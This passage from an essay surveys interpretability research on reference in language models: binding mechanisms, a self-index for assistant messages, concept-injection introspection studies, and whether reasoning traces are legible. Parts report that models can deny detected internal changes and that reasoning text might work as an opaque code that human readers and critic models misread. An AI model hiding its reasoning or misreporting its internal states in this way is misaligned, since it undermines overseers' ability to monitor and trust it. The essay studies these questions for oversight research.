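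Tang and colleagues also found a failure that concerns reference more directly. When a prompt contains an instruction to remove an object from a box, the model seems to attach a "remove" tag to the object's word, whichever box the object is in. This works when there is only one object of each kind. They predicted that it would fail if Boxes 0 and 3 each held a pill and the instruction was to remove the pill from Box 0. In this setup, CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted the pill from Box 3 in 56 per cent of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27 per cent. Erasing the tag restored the missing pill in nearly three quarters of these failures.

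"The pill in Box 0" refers to only one of the two pills, but these models partly treated them as one. Both models are old, and the larger one made the mistake about half as often, so newer models may rarely make it. The case still shows that a model can answer a standard test correctly without distinguishing two things that share a name.

Training affects which mechanism a model develops. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks to continue patterns such as "cat dog dog, sun moon ..." with "moon". When any word could fill any place in the training patterns, the networks learned internal marks for the abstract places. In 98 per cent of cases, swapping these marks changed the answer to the one the opposite pattern required. When each word always had the same place in training, swapping the marks had almost no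 effect, though the networks still did nearly perfectly on ordinary tests. Correct answers alone are therefore weak evidence about how a model connects words. In a separate task, whether binding IDs emerged also depended on how varied the training data was, and much less on the network's design.

### A mark for the model's own messages

A model also has to distinguish its own messages in a conversation from the user's. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 short, neutral texts and put each into a conversation in three ways: as a message from the Assistant (the model's own role), from the User, or from the System (which normally carries the developer's instructions). Only the role label and its formatting differed. The model had not written any of the texts, so its "own" messages here are those the conversation labels as the Assistant's.

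Let $D_{XY}$ be the distance between a model's internal states for the same text in roles $X$ and $Y$. The researchers calculated

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(D_{AU} + D_{AS})}$$

which is small when the User and System versions are close together and the Assistant version stands apart. They counted a model as having a *self-index* if the Assistant's ratio was smaller than the corresponding ratios for the other roles in at least 80 per cent of test texts, at some layer after the first third. Of the 25 open-weight models they tested, 13 had one.

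They then asked each model who had written the message and offered the answers "You (the AI assistant)", the user and the system. Seven models chose "you" clearly more often for their own messages than for other messages. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave "you" a probability of 77 per cent for its own messages and at most 7 per cent for the rest. All seven were among the 13 models, out of 25, that had the mark. If the mark and the recognition were unrelated, the chance of this would be $\binom{13}{7}/\binom{25}{7} \approx 0.004$. This calculation treats the models as independent, but some came from the same developer, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure implies.

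Li and colleagues got better evidence by editing the mark. At each layer, they identified the eight directions along which the Assistant and User versions of a text differed most. *Removal* replaced the values along these directions in the model's own message with those from the User version, and *installation* replaced the values in the user's message with those from the Assistant version. They tested both edits on six of the models, including one in two modes. After removal, the models claimed at most 7 per cent of their own messages. Installation made every model claim more of the user's messages. It closed only 9 per cent of the original gap in GLM-5.3-Flash, but slightly more than all of it in two other models.

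As a control, the researchers made the same edits along random directions, which changed the rate of "you" by at most 15 percentage points. The smallest effect of a real removal was only slightly larger, at 17 points, but it came from a model that had attributed just 24 per cent of its own messages to itself before the edit, so the rate had little room to fall. In gpt-oss-120b, removal reduced the rate from 99 to about 3 per cent, and random edits had almost no effect. The edited models could still report the last number in the message and do multiplication.

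Whether a model recognises its earlier messages as its own can depend heavily on formatting. The standard format for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to the model's earlier messages. Without this block, the share of its own messages that the model claimed fell from 79 to 10 per cent when it answered without reasoning, and from 97 to 63 per cent when it reasoned first.

### The secret game

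To check whether the edits affected only how models answer one question about authorship, Li and colleagues devised a number-guessing game in which the model is never asked who wrote anything. The writer of one message says they will choose the secret number. If the message is the model's own, the model should say "Go ahead" and wait for a guess. If it is the user's, the model should guess.

Two of the six models failed to play different roles in the two cases even without edits, so the researchers left them out. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the other four models acted as the one choosing the number. Each of the four played under two slightly different sets of instructions.

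| Model | Removal, first / second instructions | Installation, first / second instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning | 0 / 0 | +5 / +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | −41 / −4 | 0 / 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53 / −36 | +56 / +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | not run / −100 | not run / +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8 / 0 | +52 / +66 |

No edit moved a model's role in the wrong direction, and random edits changed it by at most 2 points. But 5 of the 18 real edits had no effect. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, removing the mark eliminated almost all claims to authorship but never changed the role the model played. The model evidently had some other way to work out its role, so the mark influences these decisions but doesn't fully control them.

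### Whether the edits change what "you" refers to

When removal stops a model from choosing "You (the AI assistant)", the reason may be that "You" no longer refers to the model, or that "You" still refers to it but the model misjudges who wrote the message.

The misjudgement explanation is much more plausible. "You" ordinarily refers to whoever the speaker is addressing, and the edit does not change whom the question addresses. The answer option also defines "you" as the AI assistant. If someone forgets writing a letter and answers "no" to "Did you write this?", we conclude that they are mistaken, not that "you" referred to somebody else. In the Qwen and gpt-oss models, the edits also worked mainly at the tokens that close the message, not in the question where "you" appears.

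The mark is attached to messages, so moving it changes which messages the model treats as its own without changing who "you" refers to. An internalist might reply that if the mark is how the model represents itself, moving it changes what that representation is about. One could test this by editing one of the model's messages, leaving another alone, and asking about both. If "you" had a new referent, the answers about both messages should change. If the model had only misjudged the edited message, its answer about the other should stay the same.

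These results also do not help determine whether "I" refers to the model, the virtual instance or another candidate, since all of them fit the Assistant role equally well.

### A test of "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow"

*Un-considering Contextual Information* (Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz, 2025) asked models directly what indexicals such as "I" refer to, using 1,600 multiple-choice questions about short scenes. In "Peter says that I am smart", "I" refers to the person reporting Peter's words, but in "Peter says, 'I am smart'", it refers to Peter. The study paired each sentence with a background story that supported either the right or the wrong reading. For example, a story about Peter's arrogance suggests that he is praising himself, regardless of the grammar.

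GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 were all nearly perfect on "I" outside quotation marks, averaging 99 per cent. Inside quotation marks most still did well, but DeepSeek-V3 fell to 17 per cent when the story supported the wrong reading. For "here" outside quotation marks, the models almost always chose the reading the story supported, regardless of the grammar. They made the opposite mistake with "tomorrow", nearly always counting from the day the remark was reported, even inside quotation marks, where they should have counted from the day of the original remark.

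The models tested date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the researchers checked a quarter of them by hand. The uneven results are still informative, because a model that followed a single general rule like Kaplan's would handle all four words equally well. These models seem to have learned something closer to a separate habit for each word.

The test measures how well a model interprets someone else's words, which is a separate issue from what fixes the referents of its own words. A person who misreads "tomorrow" in a letter still refers to the next day when they use the word themselves, and the same could be true of a model.

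### From the text to the world

The patching experiments give good evidence that particular internal states cause a model to select one item in its text over another. In the example of the two files, this would cover the first of two steps:

$$\text{"that one"} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{"File B"} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{the file itself}$$

These experiments provide no evidence about the second step. Most of the prompts are about invented people and boxes, so the words don't refer to anything real. The results would be the same if the people and boxes did exist. Two identical copies of a model on different computers would respond to every patch in the same way, even if "the config file" referred to a different file on each. When a model with tools writes a command to open File B, patching may explain why it wrote that name, but the computer's file system connects the name to a file.

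Even the first step leaves room for disagreement. When the patched model says that Tim loves jam, we say that the patch made it answer wrongly, not that "Tim" in the question now refers to Joe. This is easy to accept because the question is in the user's words. But "that one" would be the model's own phrase, so people could accept the outcome of every patching experiment and still disagree about whether the model's state or the conversation fixes what the phrase refers to.

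## Experiments on models' reports about their own internal states

Suppose a model writes, "This thought seems out of place." If "this thought" refers to anything, it presumably refers to one of the model's own internal states. Researchers can patch the model to alter the state it seems to be describing, then check whether the description changes too. Patching would not alter the referent if the model were describing something external, such as a file on a disk.

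Even if an internal state causes a model's description, the description may not be about that state. Suppose someone with a fever says, "It's cold in here." The fever caused the remark, and a doctor might take it as a sign of fever, but the speaker was talking about the room. The reverse can also happen. A child who claims every Monday to have a fever will occasionally have one, and on those days the claim is about the fever even though the fever did not cause it.

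### Lindsey's four criteria

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if the description meets four criteria.

1. *Accuracy.* The description is true. Models fail this test when they claim knowledge they don't have.
2. *Grounding.* The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to is accurate, but its description is not grounded.
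3. *Internality.* The state's influence does not pass through text the model has already written. A model that discovers its obsession with bread by rereading its last three sentences fails here.
4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers that it is in the state before or while it describes the state, instead of turning the state directly into words.

The fourth criterion excludes cases like this one. Suppose we ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating whatever makes it write "love". It begins with "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer the question, and the stimulation then makes it add "love". The sentence is accurate, grounded and internal, but nothing in the model represented what it was thinking about until it had finished the sentence.

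Lindsey therefore asks whether the model notices an *unexpected* thought. A tendency to write "love" does not by itself lead to the answer "yes", so a correct "yes" suggests some further step. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence, not proof, that models meet the fourth criterion. That criterion is the closest of the four to a condition on reference, because a representation *of* a state has to be about that state. Lindsey's definition does not specify what would make it about that state.

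### Concept injection

The main experiment adds a pattern to the model's internal states and asks whether the model notices.

1. Record the model's internal state just before it answers "Tell me about bread." Subtract its average state for the same request about other words. The result is a list of numbers, $v_{\text{bread}}$, that stands for the concept.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on some trials.
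3. Pick a layer and a strength $\alpha$, and replace each state $h$ at that layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

from just before the question until the end of the answer.

4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
5. Repeat without an injection to see how often the model raises a false alarm.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best injection layer and strength. The same injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making it more agreeable.

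One of its failures resembles the remark about the cold room. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting an injected thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection evidently caused the added sentence, but that sentence is about an ocean.

Two other groups ran the experiment on openly available models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used 821 concepts on two of the largest such models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

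| Model | Reported a real injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not counted separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

Each "up to" figure comes from the layer with the highest rate, and the studies used different strengths and grading, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Stronger models have since replaced all the models tested.

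The last two rows show that a model's denial is weak evidence that it has detected nothing. Macar and colleagues removed a direction in the model's internal states associated with refusing requests, and the model then reported nearly six times as many real injections. They suggest that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. But later training also made its answers informative, since the version of Gemma without that training claimed to detect an injection on about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was one.

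In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. It did so less often when Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into its states before that word, but injecting it afterwards had no similar effect. As a control, Lindsey also injected an unrelated concept. The model's answer therefore seems to depend on whether an earlier state matches the word, which makes that state a better candidate for the referent of "what I meant" than anything in the main experiment. The model also made up reasons why bread had come to mind, but the experiment did not provide similar evidence for those reasons.

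### The same transcript with and without an injection

In the main experiment, the injection continues while the model answers, so the injection can directly influence the answer. To avoid this, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, applied the injection only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a fixed opening exchange. They kept the stored internal states from that exchange, switched the injection off, and then asked the question.

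The transcript is the same with and without the injection, so someone reading all of it could not tell whether an injection had taken place. Ordinarily, the model could recompute its stored states from the text, but the injection adds something to them that it could not recompute this way.

Without additional information in the prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. The effect of wording is hard to predict. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked better than describing the injection correctly, and it worked best after a passage of meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy, largely because the false alarm rate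 rose to 97 per cent.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model's states revealed *which* concept they had injected. They injected one of nine concepts, including cats, love, truth and programming, and gave the model a numbered list in a newly shuffled order. If $X$ is the injected concept and $Y$ the number's concept, the *mutual information* between them is

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

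where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. It is the amount by which knowing the injected concept reduces our uncertainty about the answer. With nine equally likely concepts, it can be at most $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, when each injected concept always leads to its own answer. It is zero if the answers have nothing to do with the injections.

The result was 0.61 bits without the document, 1.05 bits with it, and 1.66 bits under the best of 24 combinations of wording and document. The last figure is substantial, since narrowing nine options down to three takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. But the information was spread very unevenly across concepts. In the 1.05-bit condition, the model answered "programming" in 99.7 per cent of cases where that concept was injected, but also in 43 per cent of all cases. When the injected concept was bread, its accuracy was no better than chance.

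The researchers decoded these figures from a layer near the end of the network, not from what the model would have written, and the signal weakened over the last few layers. The signal was strongest under a wording where the model's yes-or-no answers were at chance. So the model carried information about which concept the researchers had injected without being able to report the injection. In such a case, nothing refers to the thought, because there is no report in which the words "this thought" could occur.

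### Gates and routers

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked three small models to locate an injected concept. The prompt listed ten labelled words. The researchers injected a concept at one of them, or at none, and the model had to answer with one label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not get help from its own text.

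| Model | Named the right position | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 12.2% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would succeed 10 per cent of the time. Zou and colleagues selected the concepts because the models located them well, so the success rates would be lower for arbitrary concepts.

The researchers then used activation patching to find which attention heads produced these answers. Thirty-two *gate heads* in the middle layers mainly affect whether the model reports a position at all. One or two *router heads* in a later layer mainly affect which position it reports. When the researchers restored the gate heads to their normal values in a run with an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still carried the position. In a run with no injection, they also set the gate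 heads to their values from an injection at one position and the router heads to their values from an injection at another. The model reported the position from the router heads' injection in about 38 to 40 per cent of trials, and the position from the gate heads' injection in at most 5 per cent.

Zou and colleagues take this as support for Lindsey's fourth criterion, because the model does not translate an injection directly into a label. The result does show an intermediate step, but a burglar alarm has one too. One part of the alarm controls whether it sounds, and another lights up the number of the window that opened. The alarm can indicate the right window without representing its own wiring.

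Still, this experiment gives the clearest case for reference to a particular state. If the model answers "6", the report has a definite candidate referent, the altered state at the word labelled 6. The crossed experiment also shows that such a report can be wrong in a way we can explain, since the model names a position where nothing happened and we can identify which heads caused the error.

### Detecting something without knowing what

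Lederman and Mahowald argue that when a concept is injected into a model, the model detects that something unusual has happened but not which concept was injected. On their account, it may then name the concept by guessing, or because the injection makes it more likely to write the word.

The researchers' main evidence comes from wrong guesses. "Apple" made up 74.8 per cent of Qwen3-235B's wrong guesses, whatever concept they had injected, and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts it had missed. If detection gave the model access to the concept, a model that missed "bread" might be expected to guess a related word such as "cake" or "flour".

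Three further experiments separated detection from identification:

- Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok." in the opening exchange with the concept word. At the most affected layers, this raised correct naming in Qwen by 17.7 percentage points and detection by 11.4.
- Stopping the injection before the model began to answer left detection almost unchanged, but made mentions of the right concept much rarer at later layers.
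- Wrong guesses appeared around the twelfth word of the answer, while right ones came later, in one condition around the forty-third. A concept that the model had already recognised should not take longer to name.

Even the detection of injections depends on the question asked. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At one layer where this problem was small, in 29 per cent of coherent trials it still reported feeling as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made these false claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real.

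Their view can be reconciled with the finding in *Latent Introspection* that the model's states carried up to 1.66 bits about the concept, if the injected pattern persists in those states but the detection process does not use it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule this out.

Zou and colleagues argue against a general anomaly detector because injecting random patterns of the same size produced no more reports than injecting nothing. The comparison is not quite fair, since they selected concepts that worked well but did not select among random patterns. *Latent Introspection* used a similar control with unselected noise, and found that concepts raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 percentage points on average, while noise raised it by only 0.24. So detection does seem to respond more to some kinds of pattern than others, but a detector could do this without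 distinguishing between the patterns it responds to.

### Telling an injection from a prompt

If a model detects only that something is unusual, a strange prompt might also trigger detection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by telling the model, without any injection, that it was obsessed with a concept and could not stop thinking about it.

When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "no injected thought", Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought on 10.9 per cent of trials with a real injection and 48.5 per cent of trials with the strange prompt. This result is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because telling a model that it is obsessed with sushi is arguably a way of injecting a thought. But the models also failed to tell the two apart when Singh and colleagues offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. In one version,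 Llama-3.1-70B described real injections as injections 40.2 per cent of the time and as prompt manipulations 37.6 per cent.

These results cast doubt on whether a model that says "injected thought" is reporting an injection in particular, but they leave open whether it can refer to the thought. If I have a tune in my head, I can ask what "this tune" is called even if I can't tell whether I heard it on the radio this morning or remembered it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues make the related point that a prompt also changes a model's internal states, so a model that confuses a prompt's effect with an injection may be wrong only about the source.

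Singh and colleagues make a more general argument that would apply even if a model passed their test. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in an internal state get too large. If injections make them larger, the rule produces accurate reports, and the state directly causes those reports. But the system doesn't have to represent the state *as* one of its own states to do this. In their view, introspection in the strong sense requires *second-order* processing, meaning a representation about another representation. Every layer of a language model takes earlier states as input, so being sensitive to a state is not enough for introspection in this sense.

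### Ratings that follow the question

Some developers assess their models' welfare using ratings of happiness or interest, which are a simpler kind of self-report. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared such ratings with probes in eight models of up to 27 billion parameters. The probes tracked four states, including wellbeing and interest, over 100 ten-turn conversations. At each turn, the researchers asked the model, in effect, how happy it was "right now" from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it could not affect later turns.

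They read each probe over the response before the question and again at the start of the answer. The question moved the probed state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last response moved it just as far. Where the rating and the probe were positively and significantly related, the probe reading from before the question explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and the reading from the start of the answer explained 13.6 per cent.

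A rating may therefore be a poor measure of the model's state during the conversation. But the question was about "right now", and by Kaplan's rule "now" refers to the time at which someone uses it. So the model was arguably asked to rate the state it was in after the question, while Martorell and Bianchi wanted to measure an earlier one.

The states play some causal role. Pushing a model's states along a probe's direction changed the matching rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. But the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32. In Llama 8B, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. If the main cause of a report fixed its referent, "happy" in that model's answers would refer to interest. More plausibly, the model rated happiness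 inaccurately, just as the feverish speaker misreported the temperature of the room. Ratings also changed little when the question was about how the user felt, though "you" and "the user" plainly refer to different parties.

### What "this thought" would refer to

Suppose researchers inject the concept of bread into a model, and the model answers, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. This thought is about apples." Assume the injection caused the "yes", but "apples" was the model's usual guess. "This thought" might refer to the injected state, to whatever is unusual in the model at that moment, or to nothing.

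If the phrase refers to whatever fits the model's description, it refers to nothing, because there is no thought about apples. That view repeats the descriptivist's mistake about the name "Gödel". It seems better to say the model has a false belief about a real state, or at least has written a false sentence about one.

The researcher introduced the phrase "injected thought" and explained what it meant, and the model's "this thought" refers back to it. If public language or prominence in the discourse fixes reference, the phrase picks out whatever the researcher injected, as long as there was an injection. The model doesn't have to detect the injection. Even the version of Gemma that claimed injections equally often with and without them would refer to a real injection whenever there was one. On this account, then, a model's reference to its own states is not evidence of self-knowledge.

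A causal account also requires the state to have led to the use of the phrase in the right way. But an injection changes every later layer, and Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma from one group of internal features, which respond to the injection, to another group, which normally produces the answer "no". All of these states are causes of "this thought", much as the history of "water" leads back to oxygen as well as to H₂O, so a causal theory needs a further condition to select the injected state.

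Intentionalists would look for something in the model that is directed at one state and controls the phrase. The router heads come closest, because redirecting their attention to another position often changes which position the model names. The "apple" answers show no sign of anything similar. If the model registers only that something is wrong, it could at most intend to refer to the anomaly, whatever that is.

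According to theories that appeal to function, such as Millikan's, what a detecting mechanism's signals represent depends on what the mechanism is for. Lindsey points out that models never encounter injections in training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. If it developed to detect when something does not fit its context, then its signals represent a mismatch, and a strange prompt that sets it off is not a false alarm. The English words "injected thought" may still be about an injection.

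For an interpretationist, the referent is whatever makes best sense of the model's answers and behaviour across many situations. Singh and colleagues list evidence that would help here, although they offer it as evidence of second-order representation. The signal should respond to the whole range of cases its supposed content covers, the model should use it for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence, and it should vary independently of superficial cues such as the size of the numbers. Another test would be to inject the concept of bread at one position and fear at another, let the model mention "this thought", and then ask several questions about it. The answers about the thought's position, its subject and whether it persists might all fit the same injection. If switching off that injection also changed them, while switching off the other did not, the phrase would plausibly refer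 to that particular state. If the answers mixed the two injections, the phrase would more plausibly refer to the anomaly in general.

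## Experiments on what reasoning text tells its readers

Researchers need access to a model's internal states to patch them or inject a concept, but most people who check a model's work have only the text it wrote. They tend to read it like a colleague's notes, assuming that the model uses words roughly as people do and that the sentences that look like reasons led to the ones that follow. The second assumption could be false even if every word had its ordinary meaning. Most experiments on reasoning text are about whether earlier sentences influence later ones, but some also provide evidence about what the words mean.

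### Tokens as stored state

In *State over Tokens*, Levy and colleagues compare a language model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results, perhaps in abbreviations or a private code that an outsider would misread. They might also do several calculations in their head and write only the outcome.

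A model is in a similar position, because each new token depends only on the text so far. Levy and colleagues therefore use two names for what a model writes before its answer. *Reasoning tokens* are the symbols as stored state, which carries a computation from one pass to the next. *Reasoning text* is the same symbols read by a person as English. A stored state only has to be useful for what comes next, so it doesn't have to record how it was produced, and different computations can produce the same state.

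The program that computes the Catalan numbers illustrates this. It gets each number after the first from all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i}$$

Once it has written 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, the next number is

$$1\cdot 14 + 1\cdot 5 + 2\cdot 2 + 5\cdot 1 + 14\cdot 1 = 42$$

The program needs all five earlier numbers, but a reader can't tell from the list that it multiplied and added them in this way. Levy and colleagues also imagine a version that works out two numbers in each pass and writes only the later one, which would leave just 1, 5, 42.

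The version that adds ten to every number works just as well, but its list is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader who applied the formula literally to those numbers would expect 1,002 after 24, not 52. Levy and colleagues suggest the same could be true of words, so that when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the sentence might be a code for something else.

### Whether the words keep their ordinary meaning

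The shifted list shows that a list of symbols can be useful even if the symbols don't play their ordinary roles, since somebody could build a program that stores five as "15". It is not evidence that a language model does anything similar.

We have good reason to expect words in a model's reasoning to have their ordinary meanings. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that a model first learns to predict text written by people. It predicts such text best if it treats words much as people do, so it should treat them the same way in its own reasoning. A model that wrote "15" to mean five in its reasoning would have to read "15" as fifteen in the user's question and as five two lines later. Levy and colleagues raise the similar possibility that an elaborate code might go against the patterns in the training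 text, or need extra computation that training on such text does not favour.

This argument is about how the model uses a word. An externalist would add that the same training text connects the word to its public history. In an ordinary trace, the word's use and history will usually point to the same referent, so a reader doesn't have to decide which one fixes it.

The argument is weaker for models that developers have trained further by rewarding correct answers. This training favours whatever text leads to a correct answer, whether or not people can understand it, and some models' traces now include unusual vocabulary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this further training still influences current models much less than the original training does, but that a lot more of it could make traces harder to interpret. Levy and colleagues also cite experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant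 reasoning text still answered accurately. So training on human text does not guarantee that a model's words keep their ordinary role.

When a reasoning trace reads normally, the better hypothesis is still that its words have their ordinary meanings. We similarly assume that a stranger who says "fifteen" in English means fifteen, and we would drop that assumption if the stranger kept handing over five coins after saying it.

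Even if the assumption is correct, a reader cannot infer from it how the model reached a result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text-diffusion model, which repeatedly revises a whole draft instead of adding one token at a time. If one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next contains "The answer is 7", a reader can understand both sentences without knowing what led to the change. They think ordinary reasoning traces are more informative because the models that write them also imitate how people write out their reasoning.

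### Asking people which sentence mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influence later ones. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school maths problems. To find out what a sentence depended on, they removed one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the sentence again with randomness switched off. In symbols, sentence $s_t$ depends on an earlier sentence $s_c$ when

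$$M(q, s_{1:t-1}) \not\approx M(q, s_{1:t-1}^{-c})$$

where $q$ is the problem, $s_{1:t-1}$ is the trace up to that point, and the superscript means that $s_c$ is missing. The sign $\not\approx$ means that the two resulting sentences differ in meaning and not just in wording.

Eighty native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions each. In each question, they saw the problem and the trace up to a highlighted target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. They had to choose the marked sentence whose removal would make the model write a different target sentence. As a hint, they also saw how the model's new sentence began when the correct sentence was removed.

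In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began "So first, maybe I should find". Another option looks like the obvious choice and restates the problem, including the length of each sprint.

Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best participant was right 48 per cent of the time. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40 per cent of the time. Neither a scientific background nor spending longer on a question helped. Participants were right 37.8 per cent of the time with DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9 per cent with Qwen3's, which is below chance.

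The sprint question suggests one reason for these results. The problem itself gives the length of each sprint, so the model still has that information if we delete a sentence that repeats it. "Let me break this down" contains no information about sprints, but it affects what kind of sentence comes next. Participants who looked for the source of the number 60 were answering a sensible question, but it was different from the one in the test. The study is good evidence that people are bad at judging which sentences a model's next sentence depends on, at least in easy problems with repetitive traces.

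The study provides almost no evidence about reference. The participants could see the problem, so they presumably knew that "each sprint" meant James's sprints, and nobody asked them what it meant. Another problem in the study could be used to test reference. In a dance class of 20 students, 20 per cent choose contemporary dance and a quarter of the rest choose jazz. The model writes "0.20 times 20 is 4" and later "16 divided by 4 is 4". The first "4" is the number of contemporary dancers, the second is a divisor, and the third is the number of jazz dancers. Researchers could ask people what each "4" refers to, with and without the problem in front of them. They could then change one of the numbers and check which later total in the trace changes.

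### Judging a step by its measured importance

Removing a sentence is not the only way to measure its influence. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure how much a step changes the chance that the model will reach the answer it eventually gave. They stop a trace at some point, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it reaches that answer. They then add the next step of the original trace and count again. The importance of step $a$ after text $s$ is

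$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the chance of reaching the answer from $s$ alone, and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance after adding $a$. They call a step *consequential* if they can be at least 95 per cent confident that it changes the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

The wording of a reasoning step can reveal little about how much the step matters to the answer, as two steps from a trace about a geometry problem show. In one, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and decided to check again. This made no difference to the chance of reaching the final answer, which was correct. In a later step, it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". This step uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52 to about 94 per cent.

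Du and colleagues then tested whether other models could find the consequential steps by reading the traces. In traces from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, fewer than 2 per cent of steps were consequential. Models without special training were poor at finding them. Models trained for the task, called critics, did much better, but mainly when the trace ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5 per cent of steps that the critics rated most important, 55 to 60 per cent were consequential in traces with wrong answers, but only 8 to 16 per cent in traces with right answers. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect critic would have scored only about 60 to 70 per cent.

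Du and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. In a trace with a wrong answer, the consequential step is often the one where the model writes its final answer, which is easy to spot without understanding the rest of the trace. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognise than the step that made a correct solution possible. If the position of the final answer explains most of the gap, the critics' success on wrong answers shows less understanding of the reasoning than it seems to.

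A more basic obstacle may be that a step's importance depends on how the model would have continued without it, and a single trace contains only one continuation. A reader of the geometry trace can know exactly what "point A" refers to without knowing that the model had a nearly even chance of missing the error there.

A model can rely on the meaning of a step that this measure scores as unimportant. Suppose a model is so good at arithmetic that it always writes "12 × 7 = 84" at a certain point. The step has an importance of zero, because writing it doesn't change the model's chance of getting the right answer. But if we changed 84 to 85, the final answer would probably be wrong. Du and colleagues make the same point about evaluating a logical expression, where a logically necessary step has no importance in their sense if the model was certain to take it. The low scores are therefore evidence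 that readers cannot see which steps made the difference, but not that the words in those steps lack their ordinary referents.

### Rewording and corrupting the text

Changing the words of a reasoning trace gives better evidence about meaning. If a model relies on the ordinary meaning of its reasoning, rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning should not affect the answer, but changing its meaning should change the answer accordingly, unless the model could already answer without the text.

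In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues changed the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model in two ways on eight multiple-choice tests. First, another model reworded the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, and the original model continued from there. Its accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all the tests. Second, the researchers replaced the whole trace with rows of dots. The model then did no better than with no reasoning, so the reasoning did not help merely by giving it more tokens to process.

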